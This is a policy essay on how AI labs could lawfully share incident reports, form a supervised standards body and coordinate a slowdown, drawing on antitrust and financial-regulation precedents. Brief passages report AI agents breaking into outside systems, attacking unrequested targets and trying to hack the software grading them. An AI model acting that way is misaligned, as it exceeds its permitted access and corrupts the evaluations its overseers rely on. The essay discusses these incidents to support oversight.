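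Some of the Division's old letters are good precedents for AI. In October 2014 it raised no objection to a platform on which companies would report cyberattacks to one another. In July 2020 it let six drug companies share information about their factories, but not their prices, so that they could make more antibody treatments for Covid-19. That year it also promised to answer urgent public health requests within seven days of receiving complete information. Morrison Foerster doubts that the Division, which is short of staff, can now answer requests even within its usual three to six months.

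The Division publishes each request with its reply, and usually the supporting documents later, unless the companies justify keeping parts secret. Labs should therefore describe in their request the kind of report they plan to share and leave out actual reports, because readers could learn from them how to defeat a safeguard.

The FTC's advisory opinions give companies slightly firmer protection. If the commissioners issue an opinion and later change their minds, they will not act against a company that relied on it in good faith, as long as the company told them all the relevant facts and stops when asked. Opinions from the FTC's staff carry no such protection. The FTC is also an awkward place for OpenAI and Anthropic to seek advice, because it is already investigating how both companies handle security incidents.

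Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, members of a joint research venture can notify the Justice Department and the FTC of who they are and what the venture is for. The filing needs no approval, and the government publishes a notice of it. A plaintiff who then proves a loss of $10 million can collect $10 million plus legal costs, where ordinary antitrust law would allow $30 million. The limit also applies to claims under state antitrust laws. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, has used this procedure since 2020.

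The act protects only work done under a contract, so it will generally not help researchers who need to warn each other quickly, Just Security argues. But labs can sign a contract for a permanent reporting programme. The act covers the exchange and analysis of research information, so a programme that studies why models misbehave would probably qualify.

The Defense Production Act gives the strongest antitrust protection of any American route, but labs cannot start the process. The government must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence. A department then draws up an agreement with the companies, and the attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. Officials attend the meetings and keep a full transcript. Members get a defence against federal and state antitrust suits, including private ones. The Federal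 Emergency Management Agency discussed a draft agreement on medical supplies at a public meeting on 21 May 2020, and the agreement took effect on 17 August. These agreements expire after five years.

This route would suit models that can help with cyberattacks or weapons, if a department agreed to sponsor it. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave labs more room for safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. He is probably right about testing and incident reports, though of these American routes, only the Defense Production Act gives a defence against every kind of antitrust plaintiff.

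The European Union stopped approving individual agreements in 2004, so companies now have to judge for themselves whether their agreements are legal. The European Commission still writes informal letters on novel questions. In July 2025 it issued one to port operators that wanted to buy electric equipment together and another to carmakers that wanted to negotiate patent licences as a group. According to ICLE, a senior Justice Department official called the Commission's support for the carmakers "unfortunate" and warned that American law would probably treat similar groups as illegal cartels. AI labs that get a favourable letter from the Commission therefore cannot assume that American authorities will agree.

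Since October 2023, Britain's CMA has invited companies to discuss environmental agreements with it, and it promises not to take action against those that follow its advice in good faith. The Fairtrade Foundation was the first to use the service, for a plan in which supermarkets would commit to buying more Fairtrade food. The CMA could make the same offer for AI safety without new legislation.

### Plaintiffs who can ignore the letter

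A letter from a federal agency does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, so it would not have protected the members of the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance.

The letter is still worth having because it makes a criminal prosecution very unlikely if the companies told the whole truth, and a judge in a private case may find the Division's reasoning persuasive. Labs can reduce the remaining risk by filing under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which limits damages. They should also show the plan to the attorneys general of California and New York, who enforce their states' AI safety laws and can also bring antitrust cases.

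Australia deals with this weakness by statute. Competitors can ask the ACCC to authorise a plan. The ACCC consults the public and normally has six months to decide. It can approve a plan that reduces competition if the public benefits outweigh the harm, and approval protects the companies from competition suits by the ACCC and by private parties. The safety argument that failed for the American engineers could therefore succeed in Australia.

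The ACCC can also give interim approval while it considers the full case. In March 2020 it took only days to let Australian banks work together on postponing small businesses' loan repayments. American agencies would need Congress to give them a similar power, but the Australian procedure shows that a competition authority can act quickly without handing the decision to the safety or prudential regulator.

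### How banks share suspicions

American banks have had a permanent legal route for sharing information since 2001. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets financial institutions tell each other about customers they suspect of money laundering or financing terrorism. It works in four steps:

1. The bank sends a short notice to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, that it intends to share information. The notice lasts a year.
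2. Before sharing, it checks that the other institution has also given notice.
3. The two exchange information about the suspicious activity and keep it secure.
4. Each uses the information only for permitted purposes, such as reporting a crime or deciding whether to keep an account open.

A bank that follows these steps is not liable under federal or state law, or under its contracts, for sharing the information. The Treasury does not have to approve each exchange. Roughly 7,000 institutions had registered by the early 2020s, a minority of those eligible, and registration does not show how much they share. In December 2020, 19 years after Congress created the protection, FinCEN still had to explain that a bank can share a suspicion without being sure that the money came from a crime, so lawyers had evidently stayed cautious.

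Singapore's financial regulator went further in April 2024 and started running a sharing platform itself, initially for six large banks. A bank may share a customer's details there only if the customer's behaviour matches set warning signs. Similar rules would suit AI incident reports, because engineers would not need a lawyer to decide whether each incident was serious enough to share.

AI labs would need stricter limits than banks on what they share. A bank that reports a suspected money launderer reveals little about its own business, but a lab that reports a dangerous failure is describing its own product, and rivals may guess that its next release will be late. To avoid a boycott, labs should copy the banks' rule that each institution makes its own decisions about customers.

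### What cybersecurity companies may share

In their 2014 statement on cyber threats, which is still in force, the Justice Department and the FTC distinguished technical information, such as a malware signature, from prices and business plans. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI, 2026) argues that the statement does not adequately cover newer problems such as jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards, and data poisoning, which corrupts the data a model learns from. An account of how a model broke out of a test is also much longer than a malware signature, so an engineer writing one has more chances to mention something commercial.

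The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 turned the statement into a legal exemption. Companies may exchange threat information, after removing unrelated personal data, and help each other defend against attacks. The act does not permit price fixing, boycotts, or the exchange of prices, costs, customer lists or future competitive plans.

Take-up figures for cyber threat sharing are hard to interpret. Reports on the government's automated channel fell 93 per cent in two years, partly because a federal agency stopped contributing. The financial industry's own sharing body, FS-ISAC, has grown to about 5,000 member firms. It was founded in 1999, so banks evidently did not need the 2015 exemption to start sharing, though it may have encouraged them to share more.

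The law's future is uncertain. Congress let it lapse for six weeks in the autumn of 2025, then revived it through short extensions. One passed early in 2026 ran only to 30 September. In June 2026 ArcaMax reported that political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency were helping to delay a long-term renewal. Any lab planning to rely on the law should first check that it is still in force. Because the exemption keeps expiring, it is also a poor basis for a permanent reporting programme.

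The U.S. Senate bill on AI security risks, introduced on 23 July 2026, borrows heavily from the 2015 law. It would let companies share information about several listed risks, including models that become harder to oversee or shut down. It would also apply to state antitrust law, protecting labs from plaintiffs who are not bound by a federal letter. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors for a companion bill in the House. Representative Bob Latta had offered an earlier version in June, as the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) shows.

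The Senate bill bars the exchange of prices and costs, but unlike the 2015 law, it does not bar the exchange of customer lists or future competitive plans, such as release dates. Labs could still lose the exemption by sharing a release date needlessly, because they would have to prove that they shared information in good faith and for security purposes, with no more than an insubstantial part serving any other aim. But a clear ban would be easier for engineers to follow. Congress could add the missing items without affecting the bill's separate provision on coordinated delays, because the ban applies only to information sharing.

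This bill is also narrower than the exemption AI companies have sought for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

### The missing guidelines

From 2000 to 2024, American companies could consult general federal guidelines on working with competitors. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew them on 11 December 2024, saying that they no longer gave reliable guidance and citing newer court decisions and technologies such as AI among their reasons. The agencies offered no replacement and told businesses to read the statutes and cases for themselves. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, dissented. He later said the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark", according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

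On 23 February 2026 the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked the public whether they should write new guidelines and what these should cover. The topics included information sharing, pricing algorithms and joint licensing. The agencies later extended the deadline for comments from 24 April to 21 May (Department of Justice, *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment*, 2026).

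While it was collecting comments, the Justice Department took a fairly strict view of information sharing in private court cases about frozen potatoes and turkey. It argued that exchanging even combined or old data can harm competition, though it took no side on whether the companies had broken the law. It also argued that sharing can count as joint action when companies expect something back, even if a third party handles the data. On that view, three labs could still be acting jointly if they sent their reports through a neutral body.

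The inquiry does not seem to have produced new guidelines. Just Security reported in August that the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security. In September, a senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. In mid-November, the experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce were still asking for guidance. One thought a business review letter would suit the question well, but doubted today's agencies would perform better than Congress.

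### Who wants what from new guidelines

| Commenter | What the guidelines should protect | Would this cover incident reports between three leading labs? |
|---|---|---|
| ICLE | Joint work by firms with up to 20% of a market, or 25% for research; some data pools and technical cyber threat reports at any market share | Only if the reports count as cyber threat information |
| CEI | AI safety and security work, with safeguards | Yes |
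| Mercatus Center | Research, infrastructure, standards and safety testing, and some information sharing | Probably |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Benchmarking, open standards, and security and misuse reports, except among powerful firms in concentrated markets | Probably not |

The important disagreement for the leading labs is about size. Andreessen Horowitz's *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026) argues that unclear rules hurt start-ups most, because big companies can afford lawyers to check each project. The firm, which invests in start-ups, wants to deny a safe harbour to groups with a large share of a highly concentrated market. Those groups' work would not become illegal, but it would be judged under the ordinary rule of reason, leaving them as uncertain as they are now.

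The worry about big companies is reasonable for standards, which incumbents can use to shut out newcomers. It is less convincing for incident reports, because the largest labs are likely to have the accidents that others most need to hear about. Andreessen Horowitz itself wants guidance to permit technical exchanges about how people bypass safeguards. The agencies could protect these exchanges regardless of the members' size and keep the size limit for standards.

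Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel, would avoid a general size limit. In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (2026), a comment for the market-oriented Mercatus Center, he argues that today's market shares are a poor guide to who will be competing in a few years. He would protect work according to its purpose and withdraw protection from agreements on prices, output or customers, or from exchanges of sensitive information that the project does not need. This is a better test for AI labs than size, although someone still has to decide what a project needs.

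ICLE's proposed conditions for data pools are an independent administrator, combined or anonymous data, no current prices or future plans, and equal access for other firms. Anonymity would offer little protection in a group of three labs, where the other two could often guess who sent a report. ICLE's proposal for cyber threats is more useful because it does not require anonymity and has no limit on market share. Another think tank, ITIF, also wants the 20 per cent threshold restored (*Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*, 2026), but that would not help the largest labs.

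CEI makes the most direct request for AI safety, but its definition is too broad because it would include hallucinations, which are false statements a model presents as fact. Reducing these is ordinary product improvement, which rivals should mostly do separately. A protection that broad could cover much of the labs' work on their products. Limiting it to serious harm, as the Senate bill does, would be safer.

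Just Security names several think tanks and researchers who asked for guidance on AI security in their comments, but it names no labs. Anthropic had been asking federal officials for such guidance since 2023. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published its own list of information worth sharing, including jailbreaks and other model weaknesses. These requests would be easier to answer if a lab asked about a specific project.

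### A worked example: three labs share incident reports

Suppose three leading labs want to warn one another whenever a model behaves dangerously, for example by breaking into an outside system during a test. They should ask the competition authority to clear the whole programme in advance, because no agency can review each report in time. The programme would let the labs share warnings, but each lab would have to decide on its own whether to delay a release.

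The labs send one joint file to the Antitrust Division and the Commerce Department's testing centre, which acts as the safety regulator by consent. The Division is asked for a business review letter, and the testing centre for an opinion on which details other labs need. The labs also file a notification under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act with the Division and the FTC. The joint file contains:

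- the contract, with a clause that nobody shares a report until the Division has replied;
- a blank report form, with a reason for each field;
- the job titles of the people who will send and read reports, none of whom set prices or release dates;
- membership rules that let any developer join if it can keep the reports secure.

The membership rule matters because the Frontier Model Forum includes no start-ups, and a small developer that runs powerful models may need the warnings as much as the Forum's founding members do.

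| Field in the report | Rule |
|---|---|
| What the model did, and what tools and access it had | Allowed |
| What triggered the behaviour | Allowed over a secure channel |
| How the lab noticed, and which fixes worked or failed | Allowed |
| Severity and date of the incident | Allowed |
| Name of an unreleased model | Barred; write "a model in testing" |
| Size of the training run | Barred, except a rough range if the problem appears only in larger models |
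| Release dates or delays | Barred |
| Prices, costs and customers' names | Barred |
| What other labs should do about their own releases | Barred |

Even a clean report may let rivals guess that a product will be late. The labs can reduce this risk by keeping the reports away from their commercial staff, but they cannot remove it. The testing centre should check that the warning is valuable enough to justify the risk.

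The deadlines in the timetable below come from existing procedures. The agencies would have to agree to the timetable, because no law requires them to answer this quickly.

| Day | Step | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The labs file the same documents with both authorities | Joint filing by members of a research venture |
| 7 | The Division says whether a trial can start with technical fields only | Its promise on urgent health projects in 2020 |
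| 30 | The testing centre gives its written opinion | The deadline for competition reports on bank mergers |
| 90 | The Division issues its letter | Its 1992 target of 60 to 90 days for joint ventures and information exchanges |
| 365 | The clearance expires unless the labs renew it | The yearly notice under section 314(b) |

If the Division has not answered by day 90, the technical trial should continue until it does. The labs would still carry the legal risk, but a useful warning system would not end because of a late answer. The Division could stop the trial at any time by giving a reason. Because the labs sell their models in Europe, they should also send the file to the European Commission and the CMA. Neither authority has to answer by a set date, which is another reason to start with technical fields.

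An independent administrator would run the system, removing barred fields from each report and keeping the original in case the Division asks to see it. Urgent warnings would go straight to the other labs' safety staff, and the administrator would check them afterwards. Every three months the Division would read a sample of reports and the minutes of any meetings. The testing centre would check whether the labs were using the reports to fix problems.

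Several signs would suggest that the labs were misusing the programme:

- Staff keep putting release plans into reports after a warning.
- Labs postpone releases within days of each other, although no report describes a flaw they share.
- Meetings continue while the number of reports falls.
- Members reject a smaller developer that meets the security rules.
- Reports show that an expensive safeguard works, but no member adopts it.

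None of these signs proves a cartel. Reports may fall because the models are safer, and a safeguard may be too slow for some products. The Division should first ask the labs for an explanation and suspend the clearance if it is poor. The carmakers' delay in installing smog controls is a good reason to watch the last sign closely.

When the clearance comes up for renewal, the administrator should publish how many reports the labs shared, how many fixes followed and how often the administrator removed barred information. If the labs have shared almost nothing, the authorities should ask why before renewing the clearance. The labs might have had few incidents, or their lawyers might still be advising them against sharing. If the clearance lapses, the labs should stop sending new reports but keep the technical ones they already have, since deleting them would make the models less safe.

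## Giving oversight to an industry body or private evaluators

The administrator of that reporting programme would only filter reports. Some labs want an industry body to do much more, including writing safety standards and arranging tests before release. Their usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers. A self-regulatory organisation is an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a public regulator's supervision.

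### How the SEC supervises FINRA

FINRA is a private non-profit company. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the American public has to join, and the fees of its roughly 3,200 members pay for most of its work. A new rule goes through these steps:

1. FINRA drafts the rule and files it with the SEC, with an explanation that must cover its effect on competition.
2. The SEC publishes the draft, and anyone can comment.
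3. Within 45 days, or 90 if it needs longer, the SEC approves the rule, rejects it or opens a fuller inquiry. The whole process can take 240 days. If the SEC misses the final deadline, the rule counts as approved.
4. The SEC must approve a rule that is consistent with securities law. That law forbids unnecessary burdens on competition and bars FINRA from fixing commissions or profits.
5. The SEC can later add to the rule or delete it through its own rule-making.

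When a member breaks a rule, FINRA's staff bring a case before a panel, usually a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The panel can fine, suspend or expel the member. The member can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

This supervision has not made FINRA especially strict. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Brad Bennett, a former FINRA enforcement chief, thinks some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. It also reports that FINRA labelled no firms "restricted" in the first year after gaining the power to give high-risk firms that label, though a consulting firm counted at least 13 candidates.

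The US Constitution also limits how much power such a body can have. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body would then be exercising government power unchecked. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) presents a paper by the law scholar Kevin Frazier, who thinks existing government systems cannot detect the risks of advanced models or judge the labs' safeguards. If he is right, an official reviewing an AI body's decisions might simply approve whatever it recommended. But a body that could ban a model from the American market without that review would be an obvious target for the same legal challenge.

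### *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange*

In February 1959, the New York Stock Exchange made its members cut their phone lines to Harold Silver, a Dallas securities dealer who did not belong to the exchange. It gave him no warning and refused to explain why, and he sued under the Sherman Act.

In Silver v. New York Stock Exchange (1963), the Supreme Court held that the exchange's order telling members to cut their direct wires to Silver's firm would have been a plain group boycott in most industries. But Congress had told stock exchanges to police their members, and the Court accepted that this duty could excuse a boycott where securities law needed it to work. The Court did not excuse this boycott because the exchange had given Silver no notice or hearing. The SEC could review the exchange's rules but not how the exchange applied them to a single firm, so only an antitrust court could check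 the decision. Congress gave the SEC the power to review such decisions in 1975.

Public review can also protect a cartel. Members of the New York Stock Exchange had fixed minimum commissions since 1792, and the SEC allowed this for decades. The Justice Department began pressing the SEC about the practice in 1968, and the SEC abolished fixed commissions in May 1975. A month later, the Supreme Court rejected an investor's antitrust suit over the old rates because the SEC had the power to review them and had been using it.

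### The Nasdaq quotes

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded there. Dealers offered to buy shares at one price and sell them at a higher one, and earned the difference, known as the spread. They quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, so competition could in principle push the spread down to 12.5 cents.

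Finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz studied quotes from 1991 for 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks and 100 similar stocks on the New York and American exchanges. Quotes on the exchanges used the full range of eighths. Dealers almost never quoted an odd eighth (one, three, five or seven eighths) for 70 of the Nasdaq stocks, including Apple. The spread on those stocks therefore rarely fell below 25 cents, and an investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares paid about $250 when $125 might have been enough. Christie and Schultz could not explain the pattern by trading activity or the other usual influences on spreads, and in a paper published in December 1994 they asked whether the dealers were implicitly colluding.

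Newspapers had already reported the finding on 26 and 27 May. On the 27th, dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen began quoting odd eighths, and spreads on those stocks fell by nearly half. Dealers in Apple did the same on the next trading day. Investors began filing class actions almost immediately.

The dealers had a reasonable defence. Dozens of them quoted the biggest stocks and newcomers could join easily, which makes a cartel hard to sustain. Traders in many markets also prefer round numbers. And brokers often sent orders to a favourite dealer that promised to match the best price, so a dealer who narrowed the spread won little extra business. But this practice also explains how a collusive habit could have survived among so many firms. And a preference for round numbers doesn't easily explain the sudden change in May 1994.

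By the autumn of 1994 the Justice Department and the SEC were both investigating. The Justice Department concentrated on the dealers and the SEC on the NASD. Investigators listened to thousands of hours of calls that the firms had recorded. On these calls, traders asked rivals to move their quotes as a favour and complained to those who narrowed a spread.

Twenty-four firms settled a civil antitrust case with the Justice Department in July 1996. They paid no fine, but agreed to stop coordinating quotes and to record and check up to 3.5 per cent of their traders' calls. Officials could arrive unannounced to listen. The settlement mostly kept the new recordings away from private plaintiffs, who objected in court and lost. This limit on access is close to the leads-only rule suggested above for incident reports.

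The SEC censured the NASD in August 1996. It found that the association had seen signs of the quoting convention since about 1990 without investigating properly, and had let dealers influence its regulation too much. The NASD had also been tougher on firms whose customers traded quickly against the dealers than on the dealers. It agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement and to fill at least half of its board with people from outside the industry. It had already moved regulation and the market into separate subsidiaries, on the advice of a committee led by former senator Warren Rudman. New SEC rules then made dealers display customers' orders that beat their own quotes, and spreads fell by roughly another 30 per cent.

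Thirty-seven Nasdaq dealers paid about $1.03 billion to settle the private class action, then the largest antitrust settlement in American history, without admitting wrongdoing. The SEC's 1999 penalties against dealers came to about $26 million. An antitrust exemption for an AI industry body would rule out such private lawsuits, so Congress should grant the exemption only if public penalties are large enough to replace them.

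The SEC had to approve every NASD rule, but that review did not catch the Nasdaq convention, which was never filed as a rule. Labs in an industry body could likewise comply with every written standard while quietly holding back safeguards, as the Justice Department accused the carmakers of doing with smog controls.

### Proposals for an AI version

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, and would test those models for dangerous abilities. Labs would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. Start-ups and universities without frontier models would be exempt.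 The board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The industry would provide most of the money, and the federal government would oversee the body. The body could also coordinate a slowdown, which raises the separate problem of limits on development speed.

Days later, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft a similar plan, with the new body reporting to the SEC. The plan appealed to the labs partly for its predictability. In June, export controls had led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI had changed one of its own at the government's request. The SEC has plenty of experience supervising industry bodies but none testing AI models. The CFTC also oversees an industry body for futures firms, and the federal energy regulator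 oversees one that writes reliability standards for the power grid.

A Lawfare article summarised in *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes that every member of the industry body have a board seat and that the supervising agency approve the independent directors. Outside experts would have to attack each model before release to find its weaknesses. This would be compulsory because a lab that spends longer on safety releases later and loses customers, so labs will not do enough of it voluntarily. The article also proposes that labs lend safety staff to the committees that write audit rules. That would bring in scarce expertise, but it would also give the leading labs the kind of influence that dealers had over the NASD.

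The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares labs that fund their own evaluators to companies that paid for their own credit ratings before 2008. It proposes letting labs pay for shared testing equipment but not fund whoever decides what counts as safe. This is better than full industry funding, but someone else would have to pay for the standards, and Congress has not offered to fund them.

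The federal plan stalled. According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it, and the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. The three companies had already been talking, and they now hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight, by early 2027. As Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, it would set standards for testing and incident reports and certify outside auditors, but the labs have not settled how it would enforce the standards.

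| | Public supervisor | Members | Power over a lab | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | SEC | Nearly all firms that trade for the public | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Mostly members' fees |
| Hassabis's proposal | Federal government | Any lab with a frontier model | Voluntary tests, later a condition of release | Mostly industry |
| Planned Standards Authority | None | Unsettled | Unsettled | No public plan |
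| Frontier Model Forum | None | Large developers that apply and qualify | None beyond membership | Members |

The Frontier Model Forum also lacks a public supervisor but carries less antitrust risk because it mostly shares research and information. It does not certify anyone or decide whether a model may be released. The planned authority might do both, which would make it more useful but more exposed to lawsuits.

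*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* shows how the labs' authority could face an antitrust claim. If the authority refused to certify a small auditor and its members then refused to hire it, the auditor could allege a boycott. The stock exchange could argue that Congress had told it to police its members, but the labs' authority would have no such statute, and encouragement from the White House would not replace one. Giving the auditor a fair hearing would help the authority's case but would not make it immune. Filing under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act would protect the authority from triple damages only if its procedures were open, balanced between interests and subject to appeal, and it would not protect the labs taking part.

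Aiden Gomez, who runs the rival Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. The authority would probably not evaluate Meta or many developers of open models at first, so it might begin by writing rules for competitors who had no say in them.

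Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute uses financial crises to argue that industry bodies can be one part of AI regulation but never all of it (Steele 2026, *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*). The Nasdaq case supports him, since it took two government agencies to deal with the dealers' own regulator.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Private evaluators are a way to get outside scrutiny without first building an industry body. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed that every leading lab give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the lab kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains models. Amodei named METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as an example and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. Anthropic committed to the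 arrangement on its own and had begun working with such evaluators by November 2026, when Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* called for a law to require it.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects the comparison with bank supervision. Bank supervisors have desks inside banks because the government requires it, and their findings can lead to heavy fines. Without such legal force, he thinks, the industry will capture its monitors. He also asks who would pay the evaluators, since entry-level jobs at Anthropic advertise salaries of around $400,000. He expects evaluators who earn a fraction of that to eventually apply to work there, while matching those salaries would probably make evaluators depend on the lab's own investors. He compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books, and cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that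 Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

The differences between the two jobs are large:

| | Bank examiner | Evaluator inside a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Right to be there | Statute; the bank cannot end it | Agreement with the lab |
| If the firm lies | A crime | Perhaps a breach of contract |
| If the firm ignores a finding | Orders, and fines that can exceed $1 million a day | The evaluator can object, and publish if its contract allows |
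| Moving to the firm | Senior examiners must wait a year | Depends on the contract |

Public employment does not solve the revolving-door problem either. In 2014 Goldman Sachs hired a former New York Fed examiner, who then obtained confidential supervisory documents from an old colleague there. But New York's Department of Financial Services made the bank pay $50 million over the incident, and nobody has comparable power over an AI lab that hires away its evaluator's staff.

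One can reply to Karpf that private access can come before the law and make it easier to write. American power companies created a reliability council in 1968, after a large blackout, and followed its standards voluntarily. When Congress made such standards binding in 2005, the industry already had an organisation that could write them. But the example also supports Karpf, because Congress acted only after another blackout, in 2003, cut off power to about 50 million people. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Kahn quotes on Hassabis's plan, accepts a voluntary start for practical reasons but wants a clear roadmap to mandatory rules.

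Voluntary access also carries some legal weight. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a lab that commits to evaluator access in its framework can face a penalty for quietly shutting evaluators out. The lab can still change the framework openly, and the maximum penalty is small for a company of Anthropic's size. Until a statute requires access, evaluators' contracts should therefore run for a fixed term, provide for payment in advance, and let evaluators tell the public if the lab ends their access early.

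Karpf does not discuss the competition risk. Embedded evaluators would learn release plans, as resident examiners would, and an organisation with staff at several labs could pass those plans between labs, even by accident. Such an organisation should use separate teams for each lab and share only technical findings between them. The risk may grow soon, because the six companies in the White House Accord have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), and few organisations can do the work. The pool of independent experts is small too. The three labs have reportedly considered METR's founder, among others, as a scientific adviser to their authority, which would certify auditors.

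### Safeguards from the Nasdaq case

Directors from outside the industry should hold a majority on any AI body's board, as public governors now do at FINRA. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that even the public members of such a board can acquire conflicts of interest over time. Small developers and companies that use the models also need seats, because the NASD neglected the investors who paid the wide spreads. The body should not lobby for the labs or promote their products, since the NASD struggled to police a market that it owned.

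A public agency should approve each rule after public comment and be able to change it later. The agency should also review how the body applies a rule to a particular company, which the SEC could not do in Silver's case. The 240 days allowed for FINRA rules would be too slow for tests on models that change every few months, so an urgent rule should take effect at once and lapse after perhaps 90 days unless the agency confirms it.

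The competition authority should review competition issues itself. The SEC had a duty to consider competition when Nasdaq dealers were avoiding quotes in odd eighths, and earlier it had tolerated fixed commissions for decades. The Justice Department or the FTC should have 30 days to give a written opinion on each proposed rule, as with bank mergers, and the supervising agency should have to answer it. Both antitrust agencies should also be able to investigate conduct that no rule mentions.

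Records matter most for that kind of conduct. Investigators could prove what the Nasdaq traders did because the firms had recorded their calls. An AI body should have a lawyer at its meetings and keep minutes and recordings of them, and members should not discuss its business elsewhere. It should also publish, after a delay, its votes, its test results and the dates on which each member adopted a safeguard. Christie and Schultz found the odd-eighth pattern because anyone could study dealers' past quotes, and outsiders would need similar records to notice that no lab ever adopts a safeguard before the others.

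## Limiting the pace of AI development without creating a cartel

An industry body can document its meetings thoroughly and still make an agreement that antitrust law forbids. The clearest example is a pacing agreement, in which labs agree to slow or cap the development or release of more capable AI models. Several lab leaders publicly argued for one in the autumn of 2026.

### The dispute in 2026

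*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) recounts that in June, Anthropic's research institute wrote that the company expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. On 13 July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks submitted an amendment to the annual defence bill that would have let labs exchange information to plan a joint delay (Congressional Record, 2026). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill. On 23 July, Schiff and Banks introduced a broader version of their amendment as a separate bill, S. 5105, which protected the agreement to delay as well as the exchange of information behind it.

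Most people first heard of the question on Saturday 12 September, when Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the software that was grading them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

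Amodei wanted evaluators inside every lab. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to coordinate on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He did not propose to stop training. He admitted that some of the coordination among companies was "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Karpf noted that week that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok chatbot, had responded favourably. Altman said on the Monday that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation. On the Tuesday, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

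Officials were less enthusiastic. The White House refused to shield the labs from antitrust law. On the same Tuesday, FTC chairman Ferguson expressed doubts about companies seeking both regulation and exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. A class action followed that Friday. In October the administration called the labs' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. By then the companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, Law360 reported.

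On 30 November, Amodei and OpenAI both published new proposals. Amodei now asked for legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

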